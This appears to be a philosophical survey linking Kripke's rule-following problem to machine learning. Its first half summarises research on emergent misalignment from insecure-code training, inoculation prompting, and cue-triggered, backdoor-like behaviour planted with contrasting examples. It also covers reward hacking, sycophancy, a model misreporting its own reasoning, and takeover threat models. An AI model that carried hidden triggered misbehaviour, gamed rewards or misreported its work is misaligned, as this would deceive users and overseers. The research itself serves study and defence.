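The frequency of the original effect depends on both the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing a version of each trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run but not the other, as one would expect if chance partly determines which lesson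 a model learns from the examples.

They also tested the models at intervals during training. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the skill of writing insecure code before any significant broader effect appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In these runs, the models therefore learned the narrow lesson first and the broad one later from the same examples.

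In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues kept the content of three datasets but switched the format between ordinary advice and computer code. This reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, which suggests that the models learned from the format of the examples as well as their meaning.

### Giving a reason for the examples

The teaching control changed the user's request. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model carried both habits over to other subjects. When the same training answers each came with the instruction "You always speak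 in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

The method also worked on insecure code. Instructions that described the assistant as malicious, or its code as often having subtle errors, reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo instruction with similar wording, which mentioned writing code but not errors, did not help, so the content of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behavior less.

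Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it, which would fit this explanation. The correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand, probably because the model had not learned to follow instructions, so this measure could not help predict which would work. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

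Some of these results have a simpler explanation. Because the instruction is present throughout training and missing in the test, the model may have learned to behave that way only when it sees those words, whatever they mean. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested this in several experiments with irrelevant instructions, such as a sentence about which way Venus spins. Some of these instructions also stopped a habit from spreading, although with Spanish and capitals the irrelevant instructions made it spread further. The paper also replaced the fixed inoculation instruction with thousands of rewordings, which kept the reason but removed the repeated phrase. With insecure code, this eliminated the benefit. Each result came from a single training run, so these experiments cannot show how much of the effect comes from the reason and how much from the repeated words.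 They do show that Tan and colleagues' placebo did not rule out the simpler explanation in every setting.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models sometimes react to an instruction in ways that its meaning doesn't explain. They used a dataset of innocuous personal answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked to use a particular format, earlier models trained on this dataset said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Models trained with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did this when the instruction was absent, but did it close to 100% of the time when it was present. They also did it at a substantial rate when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A person who gave the answers because of the first instruction would not also give them because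 of its opposite.

### Old bird names and contrasting examples

Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported another surprising result, which they called weird generalisation. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with now-obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The training examples fit "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone would have in the 1830s" equally well. The effect was much weaker in open models.

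Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding modern bird names could make this weak effect much stronger. They put the name Michael before each request in 600 examples with old bird names. Then they added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice made the same requests and the answers were names from Audubon's book that are still in use. After training on the mixture, the model gave nineteenth-century answers to most questions from Michael but rarely to questions from anyone else.

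The same pattern appeared in three other settings. In the first, the training data were lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the contrasting lists came from a copy without that instruction. The second setting used reward hacking, where the assistant meets the stated scoring criterion without doing the task well. In the third, a small image classifier was trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labeled 7. The contrasting images had the correct labels and no patch. The test was whether the classifier would also mistake other digits for a 7 when they had the patch.

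| Behaviour in the test | Cue | Cue present, no contrasting examples in training | Cue present, contrasting examples added | Cue absent, contrasting examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth-century answers | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% | low |
| Answers in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Misaligned answers | The instruction used in training | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Other digits read as 7 | A white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

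The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before any of this training, so the reward-hacking examples had little effect on their own. The bird result may be somewhat too high, because Clarke and colleagues found that the language model they used to judge the answers was lenient.

Several controls rule out a simple lack of training as the explanation. Extra training on the original number lists produced no German, and using 20 times as many of those lists produced it at most 4% of the time. Replacing the contrasting lists with general instructions reduced the rate to zero. So did removing the names, in all nine versions tested. With the digits, adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits left the error rate at 6.2%. The contrasting examples have to resemble the original ones but lack the cue.

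Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the original examples, the task (such as naming a bird) and the cue always occur together, so the behaviour could depend on either. Training makes it depend mostly on the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example than a name. An ordinary conversation doesn't contain the task, so the behaviour does not appear there. The contrasting examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. The fraction of the behaviour that carries over to a conversation with the cue is

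L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of original examples, n is the number of contrasting examples, and q measures how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour to the task and to the cue. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the model with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 original examples and no contrasting ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples raises it to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

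The formula reproduces the general pattern, but it does not explain why enough of the original examples can sometimes teach the behaviour without any contrast. Another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 number lists alone.

The conditional part of the new lesson is correct, because in the mixed data Michael gets old bird names and the others get modern ones. The rule is conditional, as quus is, but here the examples cover both sides of the condition. The contrast between Michael and the others helped determine when the model behaved differently, but the examples leave open whether that behaviour should extend beyond birds, to nineteenth-century answers about medicine or transport.

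When the original effect is strong, contrasting examples can instead confine it to prompts that resemble the harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The harmful ones, 20% of the total, were all for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 90% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary, helpful conversations. The share of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but rose to 25.0% when they told the model to write its answer as code.

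If researchers had asked only ordinary questions in either experiment, they would have seen no sign that the model had learned anything harmful. They found the harmful lesson because they knew what was in the training data and could guess which cues to try. Tests that find no harmful behavior rule out only the cues they included.

### Predicting the lesson before training

In 2026 several groups tried to use training examples to predict what a model would learn from them. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this without training the model. They averaged its internal activity on a dataset and added this average to its activity while it answered test questions. The datasets looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences after training. For a dataset that made Qwen3-14B favour pandas, the method predicted a rate of 25.8%, and the rate after training was 30.0%. For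 one that made it favour Ronald Reagan, the method predicted 22.0%, and the result was 98.4%. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result.

Li and colleagues predicted which questions would get the worst answers after a model was trained on harmful data by measuring how close each question was to the training examples in the model's internal activity before the training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how bad the answers were. (At −1, closer questions would always get worse answers.) Predictions for single questions would probably be less accurate, because the researchers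 averaged results over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best correlation. The measure also only ranks questions for a given model and does not predict whether another model will become misaligned.

The largest test so far is a benchmark by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. It has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failing, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failings. In their best method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failing is and how often the model showed it before this training.

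Chen and colleagues developed the method using only weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable models and on datasets they had not used to develop it. Given one case where the failing increased and one where it did not, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models that simply answered the question were right 48% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the benchmark measures failings with multiple-choice questions, and its datasets have only about 1,000 examples each. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in longer conversations. Someone also has to name a failing before the method can forecast it, and few people who saw a list of old bird names would have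 thought to ask about the nineteenth century.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested the more general prediction that a habit learned under a special instruction spreads further if the model already behaves under that instruction much as it does by default. The model first learned to give its default responses to ordinary web text under the instruction, and then learned the new habit. In all nine conditions, the habit spread more widely than it did without the first stage. In one condition, a measure of how narrowly the model had learned reward hacking fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. The same later examples therefore had different effects depending on what the model had learned before them.

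A lesson's spread is easier to predict once training has begun to teach it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour in other fields, such as home repairs. After a standard transformation, the rates of that behaviour in any two fields lay close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted most of the models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line.

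When training could change only the last three layers of the network, unsafe behaviour spread less from medicine to home repairs than when it could change only the first three. Sycophancy spread almost completely in both cases.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how well the line predicts a new model's behaviour by leaving out each of the five models in turn and predicting its results from the other four. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Making a prediction also requires first training the new model and measuring it in the original field. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was an exception when the training examples were about extreme sports. As its unsafe answers about sports increased, its unsafe answers about medicine rose much more slowly than the other four models' did, which could not have been predicted from their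 results.

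## How far the comparison between meaning and machine learning holds

Kripke's sceptic asks how a finite record of use could settle what is correct in a new case, and anyone who trains a neural network faces a similar-sounding question. Barman and colleagues argue that Kripke's argument applies to both. They say a language model puts into practice the idea that an expression's meaning is its use, because it learns words from the contexts in which people have written them. Its training data correspond to the speaker's past sums. Those data fit quus as well as plus, so correct answers to the training examples do not show that the model has learned to add.

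A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is also finite, even if it contains cases unlike the training data, so passing it shows only that a model's answers match the rule on a longer list of cases. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on such a test does not by itself show that a model has learned the rule. This is right if we have only the model's answers. If we also know how a system is built, a finite test can be enough, as it was for the adding system that receives one column at a time and has only 242 possible inputs.

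### Dispositions, bias and practice

A trained model assigns a probability to every next word in any context short enough for it to read, including contexts nobody has given it. One might therefore say that its dispositions determine how it continues. Barman and colleagues reply that we would still need to know that it has a disposition to add rather than to quadd, and that new cases follow the same pattern as the ones we sampled. This doubt is about evidence and is weaker than Kripke's. We can find out whether a network is disposed to answer "125" by asking it for 68 + 57. However, the finitude and error problems still apply to networks.

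Another suggestion is to give the model an inductive bias that leads it to the right rule. Theorists have shown that transformers can in principle carry out any computation, so someone could program one to add. Barman and colleagues answer that this does not show that a model can learn new rules for itself. They accept that stronger biases or outside tools might help models add much longer numbers, but say this would fit their argument because the improvement would not come from the examples. But if success on long sums would fit the argument, then failure is not evidence for it. Their argument rests on the logical point that many rules fit any finite set of examples, while their experiments show which biases particular models have.

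They also consider Kripke's appeal to the community. Other people hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, whereas a model taking a test is checked only against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases. And even if a practice determines which answers are correct, we cannot tell from the practice what ability produces them. The contrast between ongoing correction and a fixed record is fair to benchmarks but less so to models in general use, since users complain about bad answers and developers retrain models in response.

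Barman and colleagues propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and then apply it. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d, then use it to calculate the revenue of a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. On 214 pairs of such problems, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% right when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas. Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 problems. It then solved 181 of these correctly with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the range of the numbers.

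This test is more informative than a score for correct answers because it separates finding a formula from applying it. But it also covers only finitely many cases, and (a − b − c)d is one more expression that the model has to apply. So by the paper's standard, a perfect score would not establish that a model had learned the rule.

### What the trainer had in mind

Speakers and networks are clearly alike in one respect: many rules fit the examples they learn from, so something besides the examples has to lead them to one rule. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) starts from this point and describes a program that receives a sequence of datasets and has to produce the next one. The program balances continuing the trend so far against staying similar to the earlier datasets. The paper names these two principles after Wittgenstein's ideas of rule-following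 and family resemblance, but they are an inductive bias that the designers chose.

The comparison is weaker for the target. The CoinRun training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go to the right end", but there was a fact about which goal the researchers intended, and they could write it down. This is underdetermination, as with the formula in the teacher's sealed envelope. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what makes the researchers mean coin by "coin", but training a network does not make that question about the researchers any harder.

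Barman and colleagues say that Kripke's argument concerns what determines the target, unlike older debates about whether networks represent rules that linguists had already identified. Yet they test models on arithmetic and geometry because someone can specify the correct answers independently. Their experiments therefore concern only underdetermination, which is just part of their philosophical argument.

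The target is less definite when trainers state it in words such as "harm" or "honest". Suppose a company trains a model to be honest by having people mark answers as honest or dishonest. The model then gives a false account of its own arithmetic, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. If a person did this, we would call it a lie only if she knew better. It is not obvious how to apply that test to the model, and the people who marked the examples may never have thought about it.

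If the company later marks such answers as dishonest and retrains the model, it could be applying what "honest" already meant in the original instruction, or it could be deciding a question that the instruction had left open, as people seem to have done when they counted a new stone as jade. This distinction is an inference from the history of words, not an experimental result. In the first case, the earlier model failed at its task, and better examples might have prevented the failure. In the second, no set of examples could have conveyed the answer, because the trainers did not yet have one. A temporal externalist could say that the decision settles what the company had meant all along, but the model still could not have learned this from the original data.

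Only some cases are open in this way. A model that invents a quotation and presents it as real is not being honest on any reasonable way of developing the word "honest". So the trainers' instructions can be indeterminate about some cases but not others, which is a much weaker claim than the one Kripke's sceptic makes.

### Teaching by practice

Some philosophers have applied Wittgenstein's ideas to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that words alone never fix how to carry out an instruction, and that people understand one another's instructions because they have had similar training and share a culture. If a designer tells a machine to store as many oranges as possible, it may squash them. The designer can forbid squashing, or list everything else that matters about oranges, but the machine might carry out each added instruction in an unexpected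 way too.

They propose teaching by practice instead. A system could watch people who understand each other give and carry out instructions in many situations. It could also try to carry out instructions itself while trainers say only whether the result is satisfactory, since it might misunderstand an explanation too. In both cases, the system would take account of the trainers' backgrounds, because people from different groups may expect different things from the same instruction. Or designers could build a separate system for each group.

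Developers already do something similar when they train language models on people's ratings of their answers. This training can give a system a more suitable bias, but Wittgenstein's pupil had also been trained by example and correction, and he still wrote 1004 after 1000. The proposal's defenders accept that it cannot settle unforeseen situations. For example, if chess players have one minute for each move and a player accidentally knocks over some pieces, the rule doesn't settle whether the time spent putting them back counts towards the minute. The organisers can make a new rule, but it will have gaps too.

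The same philosophers say that people can improvise in such situations, whereas machines only process symbols mechanically. This is hard to reconcile with experiments on trained networks. One model learned old names for birds, then went well beyond its examples and gave nineteenth-century answers about other subjects. Nobody had specified that it should generalize this way, and the difficulty is that its trainers could not foresee that it would.

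### Extending concepts to new situations

Concept extrapolation, or value generalisation, means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. "Prevent human suffering" is clear enough in ordinary life, but how it applies to an imperfect copy of a human mind running on a computer may not be. Some alignment researchers think most alignment failures are failures to extend concepts properly. They expect powerful systems to make the problem worse, because a system that pursues a badly defined goal will search for strange cases where it can score highly without achieving what people wanted.

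They suggest that people handle new situations by first noticing that something does not fit, then finding a description that brings out what is relevant, and finally weighing up what to do. A system that managed just the first step could stop and ask for help.

The second step is easy to overlook, but even a system that reasons well about concepts can go wrong if it starts with the wrong description. According to an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken as a counterexample. Anyone who hears the word "chicken" sees the problem with the definition. But if we heard only that Diogenes was holding a small, pale fellow by the neck and saying that he was too stupid to be human, we would probably conclude that the fellow was human, since people can be small, pale and stupid.

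These researchers recognise that observation cannot test values as it tests scientific concepts. A system can drop the concept of a human being if the concept does not help it make predictions, but we would not want it to drop that concept from its values. They still hope to show that a system extends human values at least as well as any person would. That requires a standard, and the obvious one is what people would say after careful thought. But this raises Guardo's question again of why some dispositions should count for more than others. If thoughtful people would disagree about whether the copied mind counts as human, the standard does not give an answer.

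How closely a system's concepts need to match ours also depends on what we want the system to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. They argue that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something worthless to humans. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that a system would need almost exactly the right values if it shaped the long-term future as forcefully as it could. But he thinks researchers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He argues that their motives for refusing need not be very human, as long as they behave safely on every dangerous input they actually receive.

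Carlsmith compares this to image recognition, where a network can misclassify specially altered pictures that would not fool a person and still be reliable enough for everyday use. In Kripke's terms, a calculator that computes quus is harmless if nobody gives it numbers large enough for its answers to differ from addition. We then need to know which inputs the system will receive, but not to show that it has learned our rule. Carlsmith grants that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in a new case, and he thinks relying on such motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

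### Natural abstractions

These problems would be easier if networks tended to form the same concepts as the people who train them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that very different minds will converge on certain ways of summarising the world, including the concepts people use every day.

*Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* disputes this. GPT-4 wrote it as an experiment in 2023, with feedback from Chris Leong. It argues that words get their meaning from language games, the shared activities in which people use them. Since these activities vary between cultures and change over time, there may be no single set of abstractions for minds to converge on. Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about concepts rather than words, and that the same word can stand for different natural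 abstractions in different contexts. This is a good reply, because variation in how people use a word does not show that the concepts they use it for are arbitrary.

Others in the discussion expected only partial convergence. One pointed out that useful concepts depend on a system's purposes, but that systems exist in the same world and many share some purposes, such as survival. Another expected the hypothesis to hold for most concepts but not for moral ones. If that is right, convergence will help people who train AI systems less with "harm", the word they worry about, than with "horse".

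Convergence would also help with only one of the two problems, underdetermination. If people and networks have similar biases, a network is more likely to learn the rule its trainers have in mind. Where the trainers' own words leave a case open, convergence might lead everyone to the same answer, but this would not show that the answer was already correct. That conclusion would require something like Lewis's further claim that naturalness helps determine what people mean.

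### Following a rule or only conforming to it

A network that gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers conforms to the rule for addition, but some philosophers deny that this is enough for following the rule. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that following a rule requires taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate and correct one's answers and ask for reasons. A machine can produce the right sums without taking part in such a practice.

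*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. Artificial agents that started with no language learned through rewards to use a particular signal consistently for information about their own state. Nobody had given them this rule, and they did not represent it as a rule. The paper leaves open whether they follow the rule or only act in accordance with it, because the answer depends on one's philosophical commitments and the agents' behaviour is the same either way.

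Rewards correct the agents, so they would qualify if being corrected were enough. Pettit suggests that recognising error might also be needed. Even a simple animal can learn to respond to things of a certain kind, but people who teach and learn from one another also recognise that if they classify something differently, at least one of them is wrong. This recognition is difficult to test for in a chatbot, because one that replies "You're right, I made a mistake" may recognise an error or may only be responding the way people usually do when corrected.

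Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words do not mean anything. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intentions determine whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think that every use of language depends on intentions in this way, though speakers need not be aware of them. But training teaches a model only to predict pieces of text, so they conclude that it has no intentions of the right kind.

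Part of their evidence is that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the list the model starts with, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the results for a bat in a cave and a bat in a cricket match can differ. Their more general point, that any such list could be interpreted in many ways, does not depend on whether the list changes.

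Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply that point to the word "and". Some philosophers think that a person means "and" by a word if she is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that this is right about people and that language models conform to the same pattern. But an AND gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, also conforms to it. The 1s and 0s can stand for true and false, or just for high and low voltage. If we swap the labels, the same component becomes an OR gate. They conclude that a model does not express "and" by conforming to the pattern unless the sentences the model joins with the word already mean something.

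This is a good argument against the claim that conforming to a pattern is enough for meaning, but it does not show that people differ from networks in the required way. Brain activity can also be interpreted in more than one way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that a person's concepts have definite contents, but Kripke's sceptic asks what gives them those contents.

Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion without assuming that models have any mental states. On Kripke's theory of names, I can refer to the mathematician Peano even if everything I believe about him is false, because I got his name from other people who used it for him. Koch argues that a model can similarly inherit the reference of its names from its training data, and extends this to many general terms. The main obstacle is that Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to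 use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If I name my pet aardvark Napoleon, I am not referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this requirement against an earlier argument like Koch's. Koch holds that reference requires no intention that a model could not form.

There are other ways to argue that a model's words have meaning. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model belongs to the chain of speakers who pass on a name, but argues that its output can get meaning from its designers' intentions. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes between meaning that comes from a speaker's beliefs and intentions and meaning that comes from the language itself. Human speech has both kinds, and on this view a model's output has only the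 second, which is still real meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning, because the copier preserves what the author wrote. They deny that a language model preserves meaning in this way, because it would have learned the same weights if people had written the same sentences in a language with the same grammar but completely different meanings. Requiring a difference in meaning to produce a difference in the weights may be too demanding, because Putnam's example of "water" on two planets suggests that words can differ in meaning even if nothing in the speakers' heads reflects the difference.

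This affects what makes a network's answer to a new question right or wrong, but not which answer the network gives. If Koch or Pepp is right, a model that calls something harmful is using a word of the public language, and what it writes can be false whatever is happening inside it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, its output has only the meaning that readers give it. Since readers will normally take "harmful" in its public sense, they will judge the output by the same standard and find the same cases unsettled.
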